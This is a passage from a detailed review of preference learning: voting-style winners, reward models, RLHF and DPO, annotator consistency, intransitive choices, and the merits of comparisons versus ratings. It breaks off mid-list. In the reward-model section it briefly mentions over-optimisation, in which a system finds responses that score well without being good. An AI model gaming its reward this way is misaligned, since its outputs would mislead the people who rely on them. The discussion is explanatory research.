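A Condorcet winner may not exist, even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank three photos as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Zoghi and colleagues warn that a method designed to find a Condorcet winner may then never reach a decision. They report that such cases arise regularly when researchers compare search engines' ranking methods. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives the example of MSLR-WEB10k, a dataset from that field with no Condorcet winner.

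The program then needs another definition of "best". The Copeland winner is the option that beats the most others. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. González and colleagues also scored candidates this way. Both winners always exist, although options can tie, but *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) points out that adding copies of an option can change either one. The table shows an example in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time.

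| Option | Average win rate | Average win rate with a second copy of C | Options beaten | Options beaten with a second copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 35% | 43% | 1 | 2 |
| C | 55% | 53% | 1 | 1 |

When the options are A, B and C, A is the Borda winner and all three tie for Copeland winner. Adding a duplicate of C makes C the Borda winner and B the Copeland winner, although nobody's preferences have changed. Near-duplicates are common in design searches, where a program can easily propose both brightness +40 and +41.

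The von Neumann winner avoids this problem. It is a lottery over the options that wins at least half the time against any single option. In the example, it picks A with probability 1/7, B with 2/7 and C with 4/7. If a second copy of C were added, the two copies would share the 4/7. A lottery is little use to someone who needs one photo for a wall, but a chatbot can use one because it can give different answers on different occasions.

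### Training a reward model

Language models can write far more texts than any list could hold, and no small set of parameters describes them. A reward model is a neural network that reads a whole text and gives it a score. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these scores to train the system that writes the texts. Experiments in 2017 made the procedure well known. It repeats four steps:

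1. The language model writes two responses to the same prompt.
2. An annotator picks the better one.
3. The program adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the choices.
4. The program adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, and then collects new pairs.

For the third step, let rA be the score of the response the annotator picked and rB the score of the other. The training procedure minimises

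loss = −log σ(rA − rB),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model puts the winner 0.5 ahead, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If it puts the winner 0.5 behind, the loss is 0.97. Training then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a push proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. That is 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so surprising answers change the model more.

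Kaufmann and colleagues describe several advantages of training the reward model separately. Researchers can test it on comparisons left out of its training data before using it to train anything. It can also score any number of responses that no person has judged, so the annotator doesn't have to be present while the language model is being trained.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of the fourth step. The program calculates a signal by subtracting one half from the predicted chance that a response would win. A response with a 62% chance gets +0.12, which makes the language model more likely to write it, and its rival gets −0.12. A penalty keeps each update close to a running average of the model's recent versions. The old pairs came from an earlier model that wrote differently, so one reason to collect new pairs is over-optimisation,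 in which a system finds responses that score well without being good.

Like other methods based on utility, reward models cannot reproduce cycles. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also proved that, if at least three people rank the responses partly at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A single cycle among thousands of responses may do little harm, so the theorem doesn't show how far wrong the scores would be. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that Liu and colleagues discuss, predicts the winner of each pair directly and trains two language models against each other, which produces a von Neumann winner.

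Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but replaces each score with a measure of how much more likely the language model has become to write that response since training began. Training on a choice of A over B therefore makes A more likely relative to B. This is simpler, but leaves no separate reward model to check. Asghari and colleagues found that the methods they tried without a reward model did somewhat better than RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons, but much worse than their best method with a reward model.

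### Choosing which responses to compare

In ordinary RLHF, people compare randomly chosen responses. In 2025, Cercola and colleagues instead chose the pairs for RLHF as in preferential Bayesian optimisation. They trained a reward model in the usual way and estimated its uncertainty from the last layer, as in their many-parameter searches; here that layer has about 512 parameters. For each prompt, the program picks two responses using a version of dueling-Thompson sampling with an adjustable balance between exploration and exploitation.

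The reward model was tested on how often it predicted the preferred response in pairs it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%. With 1,400 comparisons for training, the best setting averaged 59.7% over three runs, against 56.1% for ordinary RLHF. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. All five settings beat ordinary RLHF in both experiments, which suggests that the benefit is real. Its size is less certain, because ordinary RLHF did worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, and more data should not have hurt it.

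The annotator was another reward model, and the language model was tiny by current standards, with 70 million parameters. Cercola and colleagues also didn't test whether the better reward model led to better responses.

Asghari and colleagues did test the responses, using a language model with nine billion parameters. Their program generates 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. One hundred small networks, all attached to the same reward model, each predict the winner of every pair, and the program requests a comparison of the pair on which their predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a choice would show only a preference in wording. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

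They also updated both models after every 64 comparisons instead of collecting all the comparisons first. With both changes, fewer than 20,000 comparisons gave the same performance as 200,000 in ordinary RLHF. They predict a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but they got that figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond the data.

The choices again came from a simulated annotator, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback. Its random errors followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, matching the smaller reward model's assumption. It also judged the final responses, so any quirks in its scoring counted as quality. The saving could be much smaller with people, whose errors don't follow such a formula.

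Choosing pairs carefully doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection for direct preference optimisation, using equal numbers of comparisons, and found random selection hard to beat, possibly because modern language models already write varied and relevant responses, so a random pair is often informative enough. The quality of the uncertainty estimate may matter too. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) track uncertainty along a few directions in the parameters of the whole network, rather than the last layer alone, and update it after each answer.

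### How the three methods compare

The table uses the studies above to show the scale of each method.

| | Interactive evolution | Duelling bandits | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | 10 headphone settings or 20 inputs to an image generator | A fixed list, from 10 to about 100 options | Any text the language model can write |
| Number of choices | About 40 in the headphone study, and 100 to 400 at Takagi and Pallez's usual limits | 200 to 2,000, all simulated | 1,400 to 200,000, all simulated |
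| Left to reuse | The final group of candidates | Estimated win rates for the listed options | A network that scores new texts, and the trained language model |

Evolution suits a single person with half an hour to spare, but the next person has to start again, perhaps from the first person's final group. A bandit's win rates stay useful as long as the list and the users stay the same, but they don't cover new items, such as an eleventh kind of sushi added to a list of ten. A reward model needs far more answers than one person could give, so it usually combines many people's choices. It can score texts that nobody has compared, but the scores become less reliable as the texts differ more from those the annotators saw.

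## How consistent people's comparisons are

Preferential search and reward modelling both use people's answers as evidence of what they value. The quality of that evidence depends on four separate properties. Test–retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when shown the same pair again later. Inter-annotator agreement is how often two people give the same answer to the same pair. Transitivity means that someone who picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. Validity means that the answer reflects a preference at all.

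An annotator's choices can be consistent in one sense and not in another. Two people with firm and opposite tastes in photos will each repeat their own choices but never agree with each other. Choices can also be consistent in every sense and still be uninformative. Suppose someone comparing chatbot responses always picks the longer one to avoid reading them. Their choices will be the same next week, contain no cycles and match those of any colleague with the same habit, but they give no information about which response is more useful.

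### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reports a small test–retest check. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal details about them. Ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called it "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%).

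The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. The 95% interval around 68% is about 57% to 77%, and it should be wider because ten people gave all 75 answers. If strength of preference made no difference, a gap as large as the one between "much" and "slightly" would still occur about one time in six. The reversals are unlikely to be due to near-identical responses, since the researchers chose pairs that differed substantially.

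Two larger studies asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and they did so more often on pairs they found difficult.

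Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran up to ten sessions over two weeks with groups of 30 and 82 people. In the larger group, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, and 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion. Careless clicks explain little of this inconsistency, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

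A departure rate has to be converted before it can be compared with test–retest agreement. Someone who gives the usual answer 80% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. By this conversion, answers on the least stable kidney pairs are about as consistent as those on the chatbot responses. The conversion is rough, partly because the usual answer is whichever one the person gave more often, which makes departures look rarer than they are. A fair coin tossed six times, for example, shows its more frequent side 66% of the time on average.

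Economists often ask people to repeat choices between options they have already found almost equal. People gave the same answer 70.8% of the time for gambles in *Experience and rationality under risk*, and 76% of the time for health outcomes in *Ambiguity preferences for health*. Both papers describe reversal rates like these as common in the field.

| Study | What people compared | Same answer on two occasions |
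|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Responses to their own questions | 68% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney patients, easy to hard | About 89% to 68%, converted |
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger group | Kidney patients, easy pairs | About 98% to 99%, converted |
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger group | Kidney patients, divisive pairs | About 76% to 79%, converted |
| *Experience and rationality under risk* | Gambles of nearly equal value | 71% |
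| *Ambiguity preferences for health* | Health outcomes of nearly equal value | 76% |

Consistency seems to depend more on which pairs are compared than on who compares them. In *Can Brain Waves Really Tell If a Product Will Be Purchased?*, shoppers saw each of the 66 possible pairs of twelve products seven times. On average, they changed their choice more than twice on only 9.43% of the pairs. A search can't rely on such easy pairs for long, because it has to compare more closely matched candidates as it closes in on good ones.

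### What 68% agreement means for a search

An error rate can be worked out from the 68% with three assumptions. One candidate in every pair is the person's favourite, the person picks it with the same probability q whatever the pair, and errors on different occasions are independent. The person then repeats an answer either by picking the favourite twice or by picking the other candidate twice, so

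q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68.

The solution is q = 0.8, which means the person has an 80% chance of giving the favoured answer each time. If the program asks three times and takes the majority, the favoured answer wins with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. If it asks five times, the probability is 94.2%.

The cost of these errors can also be measured in bits. An error-free answer to an evenly balanced question is worth one bit, enough to halve the number of remaining options. An answer with a 20% error rate is worth at most

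1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.28 bits.

Identifying one candidate among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits of information. That requires ten error-free answers, or at least 36 answers from this annotator for a reliable result.

The number of comparisons gets near that minimum only if each question splits the remaining candidates evenly. This is possible on a brightness slider with 1,000 steps, because comparing two settings shows roughly which side of their midpoint the favourite is on. With 1,000 unrelated photos, each comparison rules out only one photo, so even a perfectly consistent annotator would need 999 comparisons to find their favourite.

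Repeating every question is also an inefficient way to correct errors. The majority of three answers to the same question gives 0.52 bits of information, or 0.17 per answer, which raises the minimum from 36 answers to 60. A preferential Bayesian search can usually do better by asking about a new, related pair, because later answers can correct earlier ones.

The kidney studies contradict the assumption that every pair is equally hard. An annotator who was certain about 36% of pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would also show 68% agreement. Asking this annotator again would not help, because the certain answers are already right and the annotator has no preference on the other pairs. Most people are probably somewhere between this case and one where they choose their preferred option 80% of the time on every pair.

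The same uncertainty affects how to judge a reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on the "much better" pairs as approaching the 73.9% test–retest figure, but that figure is not necessarily the limit. If errors were equally likely on every pair, a model that always picked the option the person prefers would match 85% of the person's individual answers. If the person always answered some pairs the same way and chose at random on the rest, it would match only 74%.

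### Errors that repetition makes worse

A majority vote tends to remove independent errors, which go in both directions, but not systematic errors, which go the same way every time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason.

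Suppose a similar habit gives the right-hand photo an 80% chance of being picked when two photos are equally good. A majority of five would then pick it 94.2% of the time, which makes the bias look like a firm preference. Swapping the photos between repeats would cancel this bias, which is why the kidney studies shuffled positions. A habit of picking the longer text is harder to cancel, because swapping the texts doesn't change which one is longer.

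Repeats can also lack independence when they come too close together. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* examined 1,726 cases in which someone chose between the same two snacks twice in a session. People were more likely to repeat their choice when the two choices were close in time. The paper concludes that their preferences shifted during the session, though memory of the first answer might produce a similar pattern. In either case, five repeats in a row provide less information than five spread across the session.

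Errors may damage a reward model more when they are concentrated on close pairs. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30% of the recorded choices. Reversing the clearest choices left most of the signal intact, whereas reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. This is an extreme case, because real annotators would not get every close pair wrong. But it shows that an overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm, because the effect depends on which choices are wrong.

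### Agreement between people

When two annotators disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. MultiPref, a public dataset for training language models, helps to separate these explanations because two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject judged each pair of responses. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses the dataset and reports that it contains 10,461 pairs judged by 227 annotators. About 26% of the annotators' answers were ties.

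*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual answers in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, another such dataset. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between two scores as a preference. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

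They also calculated a weighted kappa, which was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure of agreement is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when everyone agrees, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For comparison, two people who agree 68% of the time on a choice between two equally common answers have an unweighted kappa of 0.36.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why people had disagreed, sometimes finding several causes for one pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one example, two responses to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Ambiguous requests played a part in about a fifth of the pairs, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.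 Most of the disagreement comes from differences in taste or interpretation, so collecting more answers would measure the split more precisely without removing it.

Published agreement figures are often much higher because they describe filtered data. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers ran quality checks and kept only the three annotators, out of up to five, who agreed most. The checks may have removed real mistakes, but the selection alone would raise agreement. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two options, at least three will always match. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives a kappa of 0.890 for its own comparisons and 0.878 for its predecessor's. These figures don't show how often two annotators would agree on an unfiltered pair.

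The stated strength of a preference helps predict whether someone else will agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 by hiding one annotator's answer and predicting its direction from the others. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher where the other annotators' judgements were strongest than where they were weakest. This effect is much smaller than the gap in the ten-person test, but there was little room for a larger one because agreement was about 96% even for the weakest judgements.

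Older RLHF projects reported agreement of around 70% to 77%. These figures are not a guide to current practice, since the responses being compared came from much weaker language models.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) | Paid annotators with each other | 72% to 73% |
| Same project | Researchers with each other | 73% |
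| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% |
| Same project | New annotators, without screening | 77.3% |
| Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Annotators with subject experts | About 70% |

In the summarisation project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% after discussing them. Discussion may have exposed details that one person had missed, or it may have persuaded people to give way.

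Combining three annotators' answers in that project raised their agreement with a researcher from 72% to 77%. This is lower than the 89.6% in the earlier calculation, but the researcher's answers contain errors too. If everyone preferred the same summaries and made independent errors, the expected agreement would be 78%, so the result is close to what independent errors predict, at least for those summaries.

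### How often people choose in cycles

A simple, sensible rule can produce intransitive choices. Amos Tversky described one in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). If two applicants' IQ scores are within three points of each other, an employer hires the more experienced one. Otherwise, the employer hires the one with the higher IQ. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Ben has 123 and four years, and Cath has 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cath, but Cath to Ann.

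Tversky built five gambles to encourage the same kind of reasoning. They ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. A coloured sector on a disc showed the chance of winning, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. He tested them on 18 students and invited back the eight whose answers showed signs of a cycle. These eight judged every pair 20 times over five weeks.

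Six of the eight students made majority choices that violated transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five. One student chose each gamble over the next one in the series between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time.

Tversky selected both the gambles and the students to find cyclic choices, so this result doesn't estimate how often people in general choose in cycles. He also gave 36 other students a shorter test. Thirteen showed the cyclic pattern with the original gambles, six when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together. If all 36 had chosen by tossing coins, five or six would have shown the pattern, so only the original gambles produced it clearly more often than chance.

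Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a cycle in someone's majority choices need not mean that the person ever had cyclic preferences. They describe an adviser who picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She chooses whichever place is nearest, and she teaches in a different building on each of three weekdays, so her ranking is transitive each day but changes from day to day.

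A mixture of transitive rankings has to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser's choices give a sum of exactly 1, which is the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, and found violations only about as often as chance would produce them. The answers of the student in Tversky's study show why the two analyses can differ. For the first, third and last gambles, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit. But with 20 answers per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 0.17, so the excess could easily be chance.

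Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, however, provide some evidence that people's preferences can form cycles. They used a mathematical paradox to design sets of lotteries in which each option is likely to pay more than the next, and the last is likely to pay more than the first. Cycles could be the most common pattern of preference among their participants, even after allowing for random variation in transitive choices. Researchers can therefore produce cycles with carefully chosen options, though the reanalysis by Regenwetter and colleagues suggests that cycles are uncommon elsewhere.

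A program built on fixed utilities can't reproduce the adviser's choices if the preferences are cyclic or if they change from day to day, so the distinction matters little for such a program.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes more than the absence of cycles. In the earlier example, where the odds were 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, it predicted that A beats C 86% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 75%. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found little evidence against the weak version but plenty against the strong one. A fitted model may therefore rank candidates correctly but mispredict how often one will beat another.

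Transitivity can also serve as a check on a single annotator. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes this as an alternative to repeating pairs, but doesn't test it on annotators. Unlike with repeated pairs, remembering an earlier answer doesn't help an annotator look consistent. But it would take many triples to tell a fairly consistent annotator from a random one, because someone who picks the item they prefer 80% of the time on every pair would still produce a cycle in 16% of triples, compared with 25% for someone choosing at random.

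### Whether there is a preference to measure

All these checks assume that the person has a preference about the pair. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often untrue. They start from surveys that the political scientist Philip Converse analysed in 1964, in which many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. An answer from someone with no opinion is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A constructed preference is a judgement formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but a different wording might have produced a different answer.

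Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence comes largely from ratings, not pairwise comparisons. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed the first case as a non-attitude. They classed the second as a constructed preference because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

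Of 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical text differed by at least 15 points, 57% were classified as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only inconsistent answers, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. Some of the variation may also come from how people use a 100-point scale, a problem that comparisons would avoid.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the rest, so the inconsistent answers did not cancel out.

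Part of this result could have other explanations. Removing annotators at random would also change some close verdicts. And someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce a link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

In Wu's experiment, fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't notice 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After a swap, they praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

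The swap experiment shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make, so a written reason is poor evidence that a preference was firm. The experiment is weaker evidence that participants had no preference, because the page showed only one response and they may have forgotten the wording of two unfamiliar texts. Some participants who didn't report a swap also gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

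The main reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that variable choices can still express a weak preference. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, A's utility is 1.1 units higher under the Bradley–Terry model, and the search should favour A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the model cannot be used to identify non-attitudes or choices that depend on wording or presentation order.

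The effect of random answers depends on the use. If one person is editing a photo and doesn't care which of two versions wins, random answers waste time but don't lead to a result the person dislikes. In a pooled dataset, they dilute other people's preferences. If half the annotators answer at random and the other half pick A 90% of the time, A still wins, but with 70% of the answers instead of 90%. A shared response to wording or position is more serious because it can put the wrong candidate ahead, and collecting more answers won't correct it.

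Ghafouri and colleagues suggest building checks into a small part of the dataset, such as repeating some items, rewording others and varying the order. Repeats can reveal random answers, and the other changes can reveal sensitivity to wording or position. None of these checks would catch an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant "easy to act on". To find that out, researchers would need to ask annotators what they thought the question meant, or compare how different groups answer it.

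## Comparisons, ratings and rankings as ways to ask

An annotator can express a preference by choosing between two photos, giving each photo a mark out of 100, or putting four photos in order. The table shows how much information each answer could carry if the annotator made no errors.

| Question | Possible answers | Most information | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one photo from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits | The scale drifts, or differs between people |
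| Choose the better of two | 2 | 1 bit | The answer hides the strength of the preference |
| Name the best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 bits | The middle two stay unordered |
| Rank four, without ties | 24 | 4.6 bits | One misjudged photo changes several orderings |

Real ratings carry far less than 6.7 bits, because nobody can reliably tell a 63 from a 64. The scale can also shift between sessions. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a project with seven sessions of image ratings. To put all the scores on one scale, the researchers had to run eight more experiments in which people re-rated some of the images.

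Comparisons don't need a shared scale, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Four photos form six pairs, and 20 form 190. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) therefore looked for ways to rank sounds without comparing every pair. Ranking several candidates at once covers more pairs per question.

### Why a ranking of four is not six answers

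If someone ranks four photos, the ranking implies an ordering for each of the six pairs. Asking about each pair separately could produce 64 different sets of answers, including cycles, but a ranking can produce only 24.

The errors in a ranking are also correlated. If A happens to make an unusually good impression, it moves ahead of B, C and D at once. If A, B and C are equally good, A will beat both of the others in a third of rankings, but it would win two independent comparisons, one with B and one with C, only a quarter of the time.

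The Plackett–Luce model allows for this by extending the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets. As *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains, the chance of picking candidate i as the best of m is

exp(ui) / (exp(u1) + … + exp(um)).

A ranking of four then amounts to three choices: the best of four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. If the photos are equally good, any particular ranking has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/24. A program that treats the ranking as six independent comparisons would use 1/64 instead. Under this model, a ranking of four equally good photos contains about as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons. Counting it as six would make the margins of error at least 20% too narrow.

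Naming only the best and worst of four items is less work than ranking them all, and still settles five of the six pairwise orderings (*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, 2017). In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) used this format to measure how strongly language expresses positive or negative feeling, and found it significantly more reliable than a rating scale with the same number of annotations. Judging several items probably takes longer than rating one, so the effort may not have been equal.

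### When comparing is more accurate than scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether scores, which can be converted into comparisons, are at least as informative as comparisons people make directly. They used seven tasks, such as estimating people's ages from photographs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 online workers either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. The table gives the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*.

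| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors in converted scores | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
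| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures measure how often workers disagreed. Comparing did better on six of the seven tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. The time saved is harder to interpret, because the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs and so may have required fewer answers.

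A comparison still discards the size of the difference, so it has to be less noisy than a rating to compensate. Shah and colleagues proved that, given enough answers, the error from comparing and the error from rating shrink at the same rate. Which method is better therefore depends on the noise in each kind of answer and the range of the true values, but not on the number of items or answers. However, their upper and lower limits on the error from comparing differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so the theorem gives no usable threshold for choosing between the two.

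For a large set of items of nearly equal quality, a rough calculation puts the break-even point between comparing and scoring where a comparison is about 20% less noisy than the difference between two scores. If a comparison is as noisy as that difference, comparing needs about 57% more answers than scoring to reach the same accuracy.

The error rates in the table can be converted into noise levels by assuming that every pair in a task is equally far apart. Comparing then had 39% less noise than converted scores for circles, 34% less for piano notes, 20% less for spelling, 15% less for ages and 12% less for distances. Comparing should therefore be clearly better for circles and piano notes, about as good for spelling, and slightly worse for ages and distances.

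Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values for three of the tasks by combining the answers of five workers at a time. The average squared error on piano notes was 0.444 for comparing and 0.508 for scoring. On spelling, it was 0.358 for comparing and 0.350 for scoring. Both results are roughly what the calculation predicts. On distances, comparing had about half the error of scoring (0.168 against 0.330), which the calculation does not predict.

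The distance figures may contain a mistake. The combined scores ordered only about 54% of pairs correctly, although individual workers' scores apparently ordered 80% correctly. The 2014 version gave the error rate for individual scores as 46%, not 20%. The revision changed that rate but not the combined results.

### Tests of image quality

In *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (2012), Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk tested four ways of judging photos that they had compressed or sharpened by different amounts. Seventeen people rated images on a five-point scale, with each image shown either alone or alongside the original. Eleven others chose the better of two images, and in a separate experiment also marked how much better it was. Everyone repeated each experiment three times on different days.

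Simple choice was significantly better than either kind of rating at separating slightly different images. Marking the size of the difference fell in between and did not differ significantly from any other method. Asking for the strength of a preference therefore brought no detectable benefit, and it took longer. With 11 versions of each photo, a person could assess 31 photos in half an hour by simple choice, 20 by rating images alone and 18 by marking differences. Simple choice was this fast because a sorting algorithm picked the pairs, so nobody had to judge all 55 pairs for each photo.

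Some of the advantage of pairwise choice may come from viewing time, since each image in the rating experiments vanished after three seconds, while people choosing between two could look for as long as they liked. *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997) also found that side-by-side choice revealed small differences better than a rating scale. Observers picked the uncompressed image 66.8% of the time.

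Language models acting as judges may behave differently from people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that a model had rejected and made them more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of the models' pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of verdicts based on scoring each response separately. The judges were four open models, now well out of date, and the experiment included no human annotators.

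### Ties and "I don't know"

A tie is evidence that two utilities are close, while "I don't know" may mean that the person has no opinion or hasn't understood the candidates. Many interfaces offer only "not sure", which could mean either. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) counts each "not sure" answer as half a vote for each side, as the psychologist Gustav Fechner did in the nineteenth century.

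In *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a "not sure" button helps. They asked people which of two images contained more dots, so every question had a correct answer. One image had 300 dots and the other between 302 and 340. The 235 people in the analysis each judged 40 pairs with the button and 40 without it.

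The rank correlation between the share of correct answers and the true number of dots rose from 0.83 to 0.87 when participants had a "not sure" button and each "not sure" counted as half a correct answer. The median rating of mental demand fell from 77.5 to 75 out of 100, but overall workload stayed at 57.5. Mental demand was the only one of six workload measures to change significantly, so that result may be due to chance.

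Participants used the "not sure" button on 10% of pairs. Without it, they were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% when each "not sure" counted as half right. If the button affected only the pairs on which people used it, their forced guesses on those pairs would have been right about 65% of the time. This estimate has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that people often have some useful information when they feel unsure, and that splitting the vote between the two options discards it. With the button, the estimated number of extra dots people needed to be right 75% of the time also rose from 25 to 27.

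Forcing a guess therefore makes sense when there is a correct answer to detect. In matters of taste, a forced guess may reflect a weak preference, or only a habit such as picking the photo on the right.

### Six interfaces, 360 people

Ou and colleagues tested all these formats in searches that adapted to each person's answers. They wrote the paper in 2022 but did not publish it until 2026. Half of their 360 participants adjusted the colours of three photos, and the other half steered a small language model as it summarised three news articles. Each person used one of six interfaces, which gave 30 people per interface for each task:

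- a slider for rating one candidate
- a choice between two candidates, with ties allowed
- several sliders, one per candidate
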